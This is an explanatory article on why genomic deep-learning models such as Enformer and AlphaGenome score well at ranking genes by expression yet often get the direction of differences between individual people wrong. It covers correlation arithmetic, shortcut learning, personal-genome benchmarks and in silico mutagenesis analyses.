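# When high benchmark accuracy hides a model's failure to learn causal mechanism: the case of genomic models

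## How models predict gene activity from DNA, and what their accuracy scores measure

A sequence-to-expression model is a neural network that predicts how active a gene is from the stretch of DNA containing it. Such a model can correctly rank genes by activity within every person but still be wrong, for every gene, about which people have higher activity.

Activity varies far more from one gene to another than it does between people for any single gene, and the usual accuracy scores measure how well a model predicts the differences between genes.

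### Genes and the DNA that controls them

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written as the letters A, C, G and T, and the order of the letters encodes its information (US National Human Genome Research Institute, *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms*, 2022). A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, usually on the way to making a protein. Gene expression, the amount of RNA the cell makes from a gene, is the measure of that gene's activity. A nerve cell and a liver cell in the same body have practically the same DNA, but they differ because they express some different genes and express shared genes in different amounts.

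A gene's activity depends largely on the DNA around it. The promoter is the region next to the gene's start, where proteins bind to begin copying the gene. Enhancers are regions further away, sometimes by hundreds of thousands of letters. The DNA bends and brings them close to the promoter, as NHGRI's *Promoter* entry describes. Many of the proteins involved bind to a short pattern of letters called a motif, and the same motif appears in a great many places in the genome.

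Some of these proteins, called activators, raise expression, and others, called repressors, lower it. A single-letter change that spoils an activator's motif therefore tends to lower expression, while one that spoils a repressor's motif tends to raise it. Whether a change raises or lowers expression is its direction of effect, or sign. A model may correctly identify an important letter and still get the sign wrong.

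Geneticists describe each person's DNA by its differences from the reference genome, a single standard human sequence. A variant is a position where a person's DNA differs from that standard, and the versions found at one position are called alleles. More than 98% of observed human variation lies outside the parts of genes that encode proteins, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026). Explaining what variants do therefore largely means explaining how they affect gene regulation.

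To find variants that affect gene expression, geneticists measure the DNA and RNA of many people. They test whether carriers of each variant have more or less RNA from a nearby gene. A variant linked to such a difference is called an expression quantitative trait locus, or eQTL. GTEx, a collection of such data, covers 54 kinds of tissue from nearly 1,000 donors. It was the most comprehensive collection of its kind in 2021, when *LDexpress*, a paper on a tool for searching it, was published.

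An eQTL may be associated with a gene's expression without affecting it. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so variants that lie close together tend to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. If one variant lowers a gene's expression, and nearly everyone who carries it also carries a neighbouring variant that has no effect, both can be identified as eQTLs. Fine-mapping methods use data from people who carry only one of the two variants to estimate the probability that each is causal. Kathail, Bajwa and Ioannidis (2024), in *Leveraging genomic deep learning models for the prediction of non-coding variant effects*, point out that these methods reduce the number of false causes but don't eliminate them. If two variants always occur together, more data of this kind cannot show which one is causal.

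Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024) observe in *Unlocking gene regulation with sequence-to-function models* that a trait cannot go back in time and change the genotype. So when an inherited variant correlates with a gene's expression, any causal link between them runs from the DNA to the RNA, but it is difficult to identify which DNA letter is responsible.

### How Enformer works

A model that predicted expression directly from DNA sequence could avoid much of this. It would accept any sequence, including one that nobody has carried, and could in principle reproduce the results of an eQTL study without hundreds of donors. The usual example is Enformer, which researchers at DeepMind and the biotechnology company Calico built for this purpose. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) describes the model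 in detail.

The input is a window of 196,608 letters, each coded as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Convolutional layers slide small filters along the window. Each filter responds to a short pattern of letters, so it can act as a motif detector. These layers also compress the window to 1,536 positions, one for every 128 letters. Eleven transformer blocks, similar to those in language models, then give each position a weighted sum of information from all the others. This allows an enhancer 100,000 letters from a gene to affect the prediction at the gene's start. Earlier models reached about 20,000 letters. Avsec and colleagues estimated that the longer reach raised the share of relevant enhancers within the model's range from 47% to 84%.

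The model predicts 5,313 tracks for human DNA. Each track is a row of numbers along the genome, the result of one laboratory experiment on one type of cell or tissue. Of these tracks, 638 show how much RNA cells begin to copy at each place. The other 4,675 show features such as which proteins sit on the DNA and how accessible the DNA is. To get a gene's predicted expression, a user reads the predicted RNA signal in the few 128-letter bins around the point where copying starts.

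The team cut the reference genome into windows, kept 1,937 for the final test and 2,213 for tuning, and trained on the remaining 34,021, together with a similar number of windows from the mouse genome. At each step, the network predicted the tracks for a batch of windows, and the training procedure adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error between the predictions and the measurements. The main run took 150,000 steps, or about three days on 64 cores of Google's specialised TPU chips.

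The network therefore learns how DNA relates to expression only by comparing different places in the genome, such as one promoter with another, or a window rich in some motif with one that lacks it. The training data never include two people's versions of the same window, each with that person's measurements. The closest thing to a second version is the corresponding stretch of the mouse genome.

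On genes from the test windows, Enformer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.85 with measured expression, compared with 0.81 for Basenji2, the best earlier model. The team put the agreement between repeated experiments at 0.94, which is about the highest score a model could be expected to reach. Newer models take longer sequences as input and make finer-grained predictions. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 human tracks, some of them letter by letter. Like Enformer, it was trained on measurements matched to the reference genome. When Avsec and colleagues published it in January 2026, they had not yet tested it on personal genomes, "a known weakness of models in this space".

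To estimate a variant's effect with a trained network of this kind, a user runs the network twice, once on the window with the reference letter and once on the same window with the alternative letter, and subtracts one prediction from the other. Some users take a ratio instead. Kathail and colleagues warn that such choices can change the results and that nobody has compared them systematically.

The Enformer paper illustrates this procedure with the variant rs11644125, which lies about 35,000 letters downstream of the start of *NLRC5*, a gene involved in the response to viruses. In the GTEx data, people with a T at this position have less *NLRC5* RNA in their blood than people with a C. Enformer's prediction for the gene also falls when the C is changed to a T. Avsec and colleagues then used a technique called in silico mutagenesis, changing the neighbouring letters one at a time in the computer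 and observing how the prediction changed. They found that the variant alters a motif for SP1, a protein that binds DNA, which suggests how the T might lower expression. They chose this case to illustrate an improvement over Basenji2, so it does not show how often the method succeeds.

The same procedure can be applied to all of a person's variants at once. In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning*, Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) took the reference window around a gene and wrote in all of a person's single-letter variants. Outside the sex chromosomes, everyone has two copies of each window, one from each parent, so the team did this for both copies, ran the model on each and averaged the two predictions. Only the variants differ between two people's inputs, so any difference between their predictions must come from those variants.

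Linkage disequilibrium is a property of populations, so it cannot mislead a network trained on one genome. In *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) therefore conclude that when changing a DNA letter changes Enformer's output, this can only be interpreted as a prediction that the letter itself alters expression. Such predictions are stronger claims than the associations in an eQTL table, and easier to disprove.

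### Two correlations and a worked example

A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Researchers can correlate predicted with measured gene expression in two ways. A cross-gene correlation compares them across many genes, using one person or the population average. A cross-individual correlation compares them across many people for a single gene. Enformer's correlation of 0.85 is cross-gene.

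Here are three genes in three people, with invented numbers.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A, measured | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Gene A, predicted | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gene B, measured | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Gene B, predicted | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| Gene C, measured | 90 | 91 | 92 |
| Gene C, predicted | 92 | 91 | 90 |

For the first person, the measured values are 10, 50 and 90, and the predictions are 12, 52 and 92. Every prediction is too high by 2, but adding a constant doesn't change a correlation, so the cross-gene correlation is exactly 1. It is also 1 for the second person, whose predictions are perfect, and for the third, whose predictions are all too low by 2. Across the three people, however, gene A's measured expression rises from 10 to 12 while its predicted expression falls from 12 to 10, so its cross-individual correlation is −1. The same is true of genes B and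 C.

Suppose someone pools all nine pairs of numbers into one correlation. It comes to about 0.999.

The reason is that almost all the variance is between genes. Any one measurement is the gene's average plus that person's difference from the average. Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026) build this split into their model in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*. Here, the three gene averages are 11, 51 and 91, and the overall average is 51. The squared distances of the gene averages from the overall average, counted once for each of the three people, add up to 3 × (40² + 0² + 40²) = 9,600. The squared distances of the people from their gene's average add up to 2 per gene, or 6 in all. Differences between people therefore make up 6 of the 9,606 total, or about 0.06%.

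The predictions are the same nine numbers in another order, so their variance splits in the same way. The numerator of the correlation, the sum of the products of matching deviations, also splits this way. The gene averages contribute +9,600 because the model predicts them all correctly, and the differences between people contribute −6 because it predicts them all backwards. The pooled correlation is therefore (9,600 − 6) / 9,606, or 0.9988.

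If the model had the people in the right order, the 6 would be positive and the score would be 1. If it predicted the gene's average for everyone, the score would be 0.9997. The scores for getting the order of people completely wrong and completely right differ by only a little over 0.001.

More generally, let B be the sum of squares between genes and W the sum within genes. If the predictions have the correct average and spread for each gene, and the cross-individual correlation is the same number r for every gene, the pooled correlation is (B + rW) / (B + W). The invented numbers are extreme, but even if differences between people made up a tenth of the variance, a model that put people in reverse order for every gene (r = −1) would still score 0.8. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi confirm that in real data, too, a single gene's expression varies little compared with the differences between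 genes.

The standard tests compare one predicted value per gene with one measured value per gene, without pooling, so W is absent from the calculation. A cross-gene score of 0.85 is therefore mathematically compatible with any cross-individual score.

Ranking different genes is also easier than comparing two people's versions of one gene. Different genes usually have very different promoters, enhancers and mixes of DNA letters, as *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* (2023) notes, and a good overall score does not show which of these features produced it. In *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the high correlation to the models' ability to tell genes that are "On" in a tissue from genes that are "Off". Reported performance is better in tissues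 whose genes fall more cleanly into those two groups. Two people's versions of one gene lack this contrast. They may differ at a few hundred letters out of 200,000, and most of those differences have no effect.

A model cannot achieve a perfect cross-individual score from DNA alone, because expression also depends on age, illness, the time of day and many other factors. *Large-scale analysis of temporal gene expression variation in peripheral blood*, a 2026 study of blood samples taken repeatedly from the same people, found that the expression of about 85% of protein-coding genes varied more within a person over time than between people. A low cross-individual correlation might therefore mean that the model is bad or that inherited variants have little influence on the gene's expression.

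Unrelated variation pulls a correlation toward zero but does not reverse its sign, except by chance in small samples. In 2023, Huang and colleagues and Sasse, Ng and colleagues found cross-individual correlations that were near zero on average and strongly negative for some genes. These results therefore raised a question about what the models had learned.

### Mechanism, intervention and shortcut

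Researchers swap one letter in the model's input and subtract the two predictions to estimate what would happen if someone changed only that letter in a living cell. Such a deliberate change to one part of a system is called an intervention, as opposed to an observation of how the parts vary together. A barometer falls before a storm, so people can use it to forecast rain, but pushing its needle down does not bring rain. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a family of theories that define causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects." Philosophers have found many difficulties in these theories, but a geneticist can edit a letter of DNA and measure the RNA again without settling them.

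A causal mechanism is the way an outcome depends on its causes, which determines what happens under an intervention. For a gene, the mechanism runs from the letters of a motif to the protein that binds there, and then to that protein's effect on transcription. Anyone who understood it correctly could predict what a given edit would do, including an edit that no person has ever carried. An eQTL shows only that a variant is correlated with expression. If two variants are usually inherited together and only one affects expression, both will predict expression about equally well in the population, but editing the inactive one will change nothing. Much of the hope for sequence models is that they can distinguish such variants by learning the mechanism, and Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi even call them "causal models of cellular biology".

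A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not when the situation changes. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the objects appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations and ignored the shapes. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended one.

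They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. This made its predictions reasonably good for the original hospitals, even though removing the token would not have changed whether a patient had pneumonia.

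In both cases the ordinary test failed to expose the shortcut because the test data came from the same source as the training data. Enformer's training and test windows also come from the same reference genome. If a genomic model used a shortcut, it might be something like the overall proportion of G and C around a gene, which differs from gene to gene and could correlate with activity without controlling it. One person's variants hardly change that proportion, so a model that relied on it could predict differences between genes well while having almost no information about differences between people.

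## Tests on the genomes of real people

A direct way to look for such a weakness is to have a model predict from the DNA of several hundred people how active a gene is in each of them, then compare the predictions with RNA from the same people. Huang and colleagues did this with cell lines grown from blood, and Sasse and colleagues with brain tissue. Both studies appeared in the same 2023 issue of *Nature Genetics*. In an accompanying commentary, *Current approaches to genomic deep learning*, Tang, Toneyan and Koo (2023) concluded that the results limit the models' usefulness in personalised medicine.

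### Four models and 421 people

Huang and colleagues took their RNA measurements from Geuvadis, a consortium that had studied lymphoblastoid cell lines, which are white blood cells that a virus has altered so that they keep dividing in the laboratory. The 1000 Genomes Project had sequenced the genomes of all 421 donors, who were Tuscans, Finns, Britons, Yoruba people from Nigeria and Utah residents of European ancestry.

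The team kept only the 3,259 genes for which an earlier analysis had found at least one eQTL nearby. This makes the test fairer to the models. If no inherited variant affects a gene's expression, even a perfect model will score about zero across people, and an average over all human genes would include many such genes.

They tested Enformer, its predecessor Basenji2, and two other networks, ExPecto and Xpresso. ExPecto first predicts features such as DNA accessibility, then converts them into expression with a linear formula. Xpresso is a small network that predicts only expression, from about 10,500 letters around the gene's start. The team left insertions and deletions out of the personal sequences and used each model's prediction for the cell type closest to the Geuvadis cells.

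Huang and colleagues report all their scores as Spearman correlations, which compare the order of two lists and ignore the size of the gaps between values. With the plain reference sequence as input, Enformer's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the median expression of the 3,259 genes. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.85 in the Enformer paper, because Huang and colleagues used a different kind of correlation, a selected set of genes, and RNA measurements from a different laboratory method than the one behind Enformer's training data. The 0.57 does confirm that the model's output is relevant to these cells.

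The results for the personal sequences follow. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* (Dubey and Shen, 2026) lists the averages in the last column.

| Model | Letters of DNA that affect a prediction | Cross-gene correlation, average over people | Cross-individual correlation, average over genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 197,000 | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| Basenji2 | 55,000 | 0.51 | 0.037 |
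| ExPecto | 40,000 | 0.52 | 0.034 |
| Xpresso | 10,500 | 0.32 | 0.007 |

The cross-gene correlations are almost the same as the scores on the reference genome, because one person's variants hardly change the ranking of thousands of genes. The correlations across people are close to zero, and averaging the predictions of all four models improved them only slightly.

The models' scores averaged near zero, but the scores for individual genes spread widely on both sides of zero. Enformer's cross-individual correlation was strongly positive for *SLFN5* but strongly negative for *SNHG5*, where the people with the highest predictions tended to have the least RNA.

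Huang and colleagues tested whether the negative scores came from genes on which inherited variants have little influence, since the sign would be a matter of chance for those genes. They compared each gene's score with the strength of its best eQTL. Genes with strong eQTLs had larger correlations in absolute size, but they were no more likely to have positive ones. The models apparently responded to DNA differences that matter but often predicted the direction of the effect incorrectly. Genes whose best eQTL lay close to the gene's start did slightly better, though many of these also had strongly negative scores.

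Earlier evaluations had mostly examined variants one at a time, using eQTL studies or reporter assays, which measure the activity of short DNA sequences placed next to a test gene. Huang and colleagues point out that linkage disequilibrium makes it hard to identify the causal variant in an eQTL study, and that a reporter assay avoids this problem but removes the sequence from its normal surroundings in the genome. A personal sequence contains all of a person's single-letter variants within the model's window, so it includes the causal variant even if no one has identified it. However, each gene gets a single score for the combined effect of all these variants, and that score alone is not enough to identify which variant caused the model's error.

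### Brain tissue from 839 people

Sasse and colleagues used data from two studies of ageing at Rush University in Chicago, which had sequenced participants' DNA from blood and measured RNA in the cerebral cortex after death. Enformer has no output for exactly this kind of RNA measurement, so the team fitted a weighted sum of its 5,313 human tracks to each gene's average expression in GTEx cortex samples. The fit used only the reference sequence and population averages, so it added no information about differences between people. The team also tried Enformer's single track for adult brain and got similar results.

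Across 13,397 genes, Enformer's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 with average expression in the cortex. For the 3,401 genes in regions that Enformer had not trained on, the correlation was 0.51.

The team then ran Enformer on the personal sequences of the 839 people. The model did well on the gene *DDX11*, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with measured expression. In silico mutagenesis showed that the prediction depended on a single letter, which fine-mapping had already identified as causal. Enformer had found this letter without any data on how people differ. The altered letter extends a motif that lowers expression, which gives biologists a mechanism to test.

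That 0.85 is close to the highest correlation possible. If inherited differences account for a share h² of the variance in a gene's measured expression (its heritability), and everything else is unrelated to them, the highest correlation a prediction from DNA could have with the measurements is √h². A model would reach it by predicting the inherited part exactly. For *DDX11*, h² is about 0.8, so the maximum is about 0.89.

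*DDX11* was an exception. When the team ran the same test on 6,825 genes, the average correlation was 0.01. To save computing time, they used a random sample of the genes active in the cortex.

The usual formula alone could not show which of these correlations were more than chance. People who share one variant tend to share its neighbours, so almost any weighting of a gene's variants will correlate somewhat with its expression. Sasse and colleagues therefore made 50 dummy predictors for each gene by giving every variant a random weight and adding up the weights of the variants each person carried. They counted Enformer's correlation as significant if its absolute size clearly exceeded that of the dummies' correlations. This comparison ignores the sign, so a correlation can be significant even when Enformer predicts higher expression for people whose expression tends to be lower.

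Enformer's predictions correlated significantly with measured expression for 598 genes, but for 195 of these, about a third, the correlation was negative. For *GSTM3*, for example, it was −0.49. Random guessing would get about half the directions wrong, so Enformer does have some information about direction. But the correlation test needs RNA from hundreds of people, so someone who has only a patient's DNA can't use it to tell whether Enformer gets the direction right for a particular gene.

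Enformer did worse on the genes where one would hope for the clearest results. The team repeated the analysis on 184 genes for which earlier fine-mapping had identified causal variants, and 80 (43%) had negative correlations. They also averaged Enformer's predictions over slightly shifted windows and both DNA strands, a standard way to steady its output. The significant correlations kept the same sign in about 96% of cases, so the errors are not just noise in individual runs.

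Sasse and colleagues also checked whether the problem was specific to Enformer. They trained a much simpler network to predict each gene's average expression in the cortex from the 40,001 letters around the gene's start in the reference genome. The network had one layer of 900 motif filters, each ten letters wide, then a step that averaged the filters' responses over stretches of 900 letters, and then one small hidden layer. It had no transformer blocks and only one kind of output.

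This network reached a cross-gene correlation of 0.57, almost the same as Enformer's, and had the same problem with direction on the personal sequences of 190 people. Enformer's size and attention mechanism therefore do not explain the problem. Both networks were trained on differences between places in one genome, and Sasse and colleagues expect other models trained this way to have the same weakness. The experiment is consistent with this training being the cause but does not prove it, because the team did not train a matching network on many people's genomes for comparison.

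### How much could any model predict?

Some of the shortfall comes from factors that are not in the models' input. A gene's expression also depends on age, illness and other non-genetic influences, and on variants outside the model's window, such as a variant on another chromosome that may alter a protein regulating the gene. RNA measurements also contain error. These factors lower the highest correlation a model could reach. If variants within the window account for 5% of the variation in a gene's measured expression (a heritability of 5%), even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only 0.22. A low cross-individual correlation is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the highest one achievable.

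Both teams got one from PrediXcan, a much older and simpler method that fits a separate linear formula for each gene. The formula takes no DNA sequence as input, only a list of variants near the gene and the number of copies of each that a person carries (0, 1 or 2). The prediction is

ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

where xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j, bⱼ is the change in expression that goes with each copy, and b₀ is a constant. If b₁ is −3, someone with two copies of the first variant gets a prediction 6 units lower than someone with none.

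A gene may have hundreds of variants nearby and only a few hundred donors, so ordinary regression would fit the noise. PrediXcan uses a method called the elastic net, which chooses the weights that minimise

½ Σ(y − ŷ)² + α [ρ Σ|bⱼ| + ½(1 − ρ) Σbⱼ²]

The first term is the prediction error, summed over people. The rest penalises large weights, where α sets the strength of the penalty and ρ sets the balance between its two parts. The absolute values push most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of variants. The squares keep the remaining weights stable when variants are strongly correlated, as neighbouring variants usually are.

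If this formula predicts expression in people whose RNA was not used to fit it, the variants near the gene must carry at least that much information about its expression. A sequence model that reads the same stretch of DNA has access to the same variants, so the linear score is an approximate lower bound on how predictable expression is from that DNA. Better predictions may be possible because the formula leaves out rare variants and any effect that depends on two variants in combination. The bound is only approximate because a variant inside the window can stand in for a causal one just outside it if people usually inherit the two together, and the sequence model would have no way to use that association.

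Huang and colleagues fitted such formulas to common variants within Enformer's window and tested them on people left out of the fitting. The average cross-individual correlation was about 0.25, compared with 0.045 for Enformer.

In a stricter comparison, Sasse and colleagues tested Enformer against a PrediXcan model that its developers had fitted to GTEx cortex samples. Neither model was trained on data from the 839 people. Among the 1,570 genes with a PrediXcan formula, PrediXcan's predictions correlated significantly with measured expression for 921 genes, and Enformer's for 162. The average correlation was 0.26 for PrediXcan and 0.02 for Enformer. All of PrediXcan's significant correlations were positive.

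When the team ignored the signs of Enformer's correlations, the two methods tended to do well on the same genes (their scores had a correlation of 0.58). This is further evidence that Enformer often detects that a gene's expression varies with its DNA but gets the direction wrong.

PrediXcan has a large advantage over the neural network because it learns from many people's measurements of the very gene it will predict. It can also predict correctly from a variant that has no effect itself but is often inherited with the causal one, so its better results don't show that its linear formula captures gene regulation better. It cannot predict the effect of a variant that was absent from its data. Huang and colleagues therefore describe it as a "minimum baseline" and not as a competing approach. Its results do rule out the most convenient explanation of the neural network's low scores, that the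 DNA contained no signal to find.

### AlphaGenome and its successor

The models in the 2023 studies are now old. In *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, Shen (2025) tested a newer model, AlphaGenome, on personal genomes, using data on 953 GTEx donors and 50 tissues. AlphaGenome's developers had not done such a test.

Running AlphaGenome on every gene and donor would have taken too much computation, so Shen picked 300 genes. He first fitted an elastic net to each gene in each tissue and calculated R², the share of variance in expression that it explained in people left out of the fitting. He sorted the genes into ten bins, from those with an R² of zero or below to those above 0.5, and drew 30 at random from each. The sample covers the full range of predictability but contains far more highly predictable genes than a random draw would, so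 its totals don't estimate how AlphaGenome would do across the whole genome.

AlphaGenome already has outputs for GTEx tissues. For Enformer, Shen trained a linear layer on the network's internal representations to predict average expression in each tissue. Neither model had trained on individual people's expression. Many genes are active in several tissues, and Shen calculated a separate correlation across donors for each gene-tissue pair.

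| | Positive correlations | Negative correlations | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | 2,459 | 971 | 72% |
| Enformer | 1,557 | 1,873 | 45% |

A model with no information about direction would get about half of these right, and Enformer did slightly worse. AlphaGenome did clearly better. Its median correlation was 0.07 higher than Enformer's, and in direct comparisons it was significantly better for 1,374 gene–tissue pairs and significantly worse for 430. The counts somewhat overstate the evidence, because one gene can appear many times and even a tiny correlation counts as positive or negative.

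Some of the reversals were large, as with the gene *CUTALP* in lung tissue, where Enformer's correlation was −0.81 and AlphaGenome's was +0.82. The similar sizes suggest that both models responded to the same DNA differences, or to ones that people inherit together, and that only AlphaGenome predicted the direction of their effect correctly.

Shen attributes the improvement to AlphaGenome's finer resolution, its longer window and the wider range of experiments in its training data, but the test cannot separate their effects. Part of the gap may also come from the added linear layer, since AlphaGenome had learned to predict GTEx expression directly and Enformer had not. But the result agrees with Avsec and colleagues' finding that AlphaGenome predicted the direction of single-variant eQTL effects better than earlier models.

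AlphaGenome still trailed the methods that learn from individuals. It significantly outperformed the elastic net for only 218 gene–tissue pairs, and for only 63 did it significantly outperform a random forest, which combines many decision trees. One of its better cases was *ABI3* in fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, where AlphaGenome and the random forest both reached a correlation of about 0.45 and the elastic net's was slightly negative. AlphaGenome and the random forest both separated people into high- and low-expression groups and gave the most weight to the same single-letter change. Within each group, however, the two models' predictions were largely unrelated.

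A later test on different people and cells was less encouraging. In *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, Li, Luo and Huang (2026) returned to the Geuvadis cell lines and ran AlphaGenome, without further training, on the genomes of 100 people. It did better than Enformer and Borzoi, a model released between Enformer and AlphaGenome, but its correlations remained modest. For 64 of 200 genes, it passed a test that counted only correlations in the right direction, though the threshold was lenient enough that about 20 genes would have passed by chance. For *HLA-DQA1*, an immune gene, AlphaGenome's correlation was still negative, at −0.153, compared with −0.257 for Enformer.

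Li and colleagues also set aside 287 genes on two chromosomes. Linear formulas fitted separately to each gene averaged 0.216 across people. AlphaGenome tended to do better on genes with stronger nearby genetic influences, but even on those genes it scored well below the linear formulas.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed two possible explanations for the models' errors. The models might correctly predict a variant's local effect, such as whether it makes the surrounding DNA more accessible to proteins, but fail to translate this into expression. Or they might already get the local effect wrong. In the same study, Li and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's accessibility predictions with measurements available for some of the Geuvadis donors. The average correlation across people was only 0.168, which suggests that the model already gets the local effect wrong.

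Measured accessibility, by contrast, was informative with hardly any modelling. Li and colleagues added up the signal in the 64,000 letters around each of the set-aside genes, and the total had an average correlation of 0.140 with expression across people. A network trained on other genes using DNA alone scored about zero on these genes, and adding the accessibility data raised its score to 0.129. However, a model that uses only DNA lacks some of this information, because accessibility also depends on the state of a person's cells at the time of measurement. Neither the 0.168 nor the 0.140 is therefore purely a measure of what sequence models have failed to learn.

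DeepMind released a successor on 11 November 2026, which Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) announced in *AlphaGenome 2*. The user now specifies a tissue, cell type or cell state along with the million letters of DNA, and the training data include measurements from single cells. The sequences still come from the reference human and mouse genomes. In one stage, the final network is trained on randomly mutated DNA, but its targets are the averaged predictions of eight earlier networks rather than measurements from cells that carry the mutations.

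Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that AlphaGenome 2 finds twice as many causal single-cell eQTLs as earlier models, at a setting where 90% of the variants it picks out are correct. This tests whether a model can find the variants that matter, which even Enformer could often do for genes whose direction it got wrong. As of early December 2026, nobody had published a test of AlphaGenome 2 on personal genomes.

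## Which DNA differences produce the wrong predictions

To find out which variants turned the predictions the wrong way, Sasse and colleagues took Enformer's output apart one letter at a time.

### Changing one letter at a time

In silico mutagenesis starts from the reference sequence around a gene and the model's prediction for it. The user changes one letter, say a G to an A, runs the model again and records the difference between the two predictions. Then the user restores the G and tries the next change. A complete map covers all three alternative letters at every position, which for Enformer's window means 3 × 196,608, or 589,824, extra runs. *Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016), which describes an early network for predicting DNA accessibility, reduced such a map to two scores per position, a loss score for the largest fall in the prediction that any change there produces and a gain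 score for the largest rise. High loss scores tend to mark existing motifs, because a mutation there can disrupt them.

For differences between people, only the letters that vary matter. Let Δⱼ be the change in the prediction when variant j alone replaces the reference letter, and let xⱼ be the number of copies a person carries (0, 1 or 2). Adding up the separate changes gives an estimate of the model's prediction for that person:

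prediction ≈ reference prediction + ½ Σ xⱼΔⱼ

The factor of ½ comes from averaging over the person's two copies of the window. Suppose the reference prediction is 50, variant A changes it by −4 and variant B changes it by +1. The prediction for someone with two copies of A and one of B is then 50 + ½(−8 + 1), or 46.5. PrediXcan uses the same kind of formula, but its weights come from measurements on many people, whereas the weights here come from the network.

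The sum is inaccurate when variants interact. Suppose two variants fall in the same motif and either one is enough to destroy it. Each may lower the prediction by 4 on its own, and the two together would also lower it by 4, but the sum would give 8. A neural network can represent such interactions, so Sasse and colleagues checked the approximation before relying on it, and found it reasonable for 95% of the genes they examined. For most of these genes, Enformer therefore behaves much like a weighted sum on the variation that real people carry, so we can ask which terms contribute most to its predictions.

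### A few variants decide the direction

A variant's contribution to the predicted differences between people depends on its effect and how common it is. In a population that mates at random, a variant with effect Δ that is present on a share p of chromosomes adds p(1 − p)Δ²/2 to the variance of the predictions, ignoring its correlation with neighbouring variants. A variant with an effect of 1 that is present on half of all chromosomes adds 0.125, while one with an effect of 3 that is present on one chromosome in a thousand adds about 0.0045.

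Sasse and colleagues studied 256 genes where Enformer's predictions clearly correlated with measured expression, positively or negatively. In each gene, they looked for the driver variants, which account for most of the variation in the model's predictions between people. A single variant drove the predictions in 32% of the genes, and 85% had five drivers or fewer, so a wrong prediction for a gene usually results from a few DNA letters.

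The team then compared each driver's predicted direction with the eQTL data. For every variant, they fitted a line relating the gene's expression in each person to the number of copies of the variant that person carries. They called a driver supported if the line sloped in the same direction as Enformer's predicted effect, and unsupported if it didn't. Genes with negative correlations had almost exclusively unsupported drivers, while genes with positive correlations had supported ones. *GSTM3*, whose correlation was −0.49, has 706 common variants in Enformer's window. Two of them drove the predictions, and both were unsupported.

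When one variant drives a gene's predictions, those predictions rise or fall with the number of copies people carry, so if measured expression changes in the opposite direction, the correlation between predicted and measured expression must be negative. The small number of variants responsible is more informative, because the errors could have been spread over hundreds of small effects.

One objection to using eQTL slopes as the standard is that linkage disequilibrium confounds them. Suppose variant A raises expression by 2 units per copy, its neighbour B has no effect on it, and everyone who carries one carries the other. Both will have a slope of +2. A model that predicts +2 for A and 0 for B is right about both, even though B's slope is large. A small predicted effect for a variant with a large slope is therefore not evidence of an error, and Sasse and colleagues did not count such cases.

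A conflict in sign, by contrast, means that the model's prediction for the gene is wrong. Suppose the model predicts −2 for B and almost nothing for the other variants. If that were correct, people with more copies of B would have less RNA, but they have more. Either the predicted effect of B is wrong, or a linked variant raises expression more strongly than B lowers it and the model has missed that variant's effect. Sasse and colleagues conclude that a conflict "strongly suggests" an error in the driver's own effect, which is reasonable but not proven, since a missed linked variant could also explain the conflict.

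Agreement is weaker evidence than conflict. If the model had predicted +2 for B, B would count as a supported driver and the gene's correlation would be positive, even though editing B in a cell would change nothing. The model may have predicted some genes correctly through this kind of accident.

Sasse and colleagues also looked for a common cause in the DNA around the drivers. If Enformer had learned one motif's effect backwards, for example by treating a repressor's motif as an activator's, that motif should appear repeatedly near the unsupported drivers. They found no such enrichment. Most drivers also lay outside what the team calls attributional motifs, short stretches where mutagenesis gives neighbouring letters consistent scores. One would expect such a stretch wherever the model had learned a protein's binding site, as it apparently had for *DDX11*. Most drivers were, however, close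 to the gene's start.

### The pull of the promoter

Most of Enformer's window has little influence on its predictions. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, blanked out the outer parts of the window and measured how much of the variation in expression the model could still explain. With only 1,001 letters around the gene's start, about 0.5% of the window, it explained roughly two-thirds as much variation as it did with the full window. The outer two-thirds of the window added only about 1% of the total explained variation, although they contain about 20% of the known eQTLs and 25% of experimentally confirmed enhancers.

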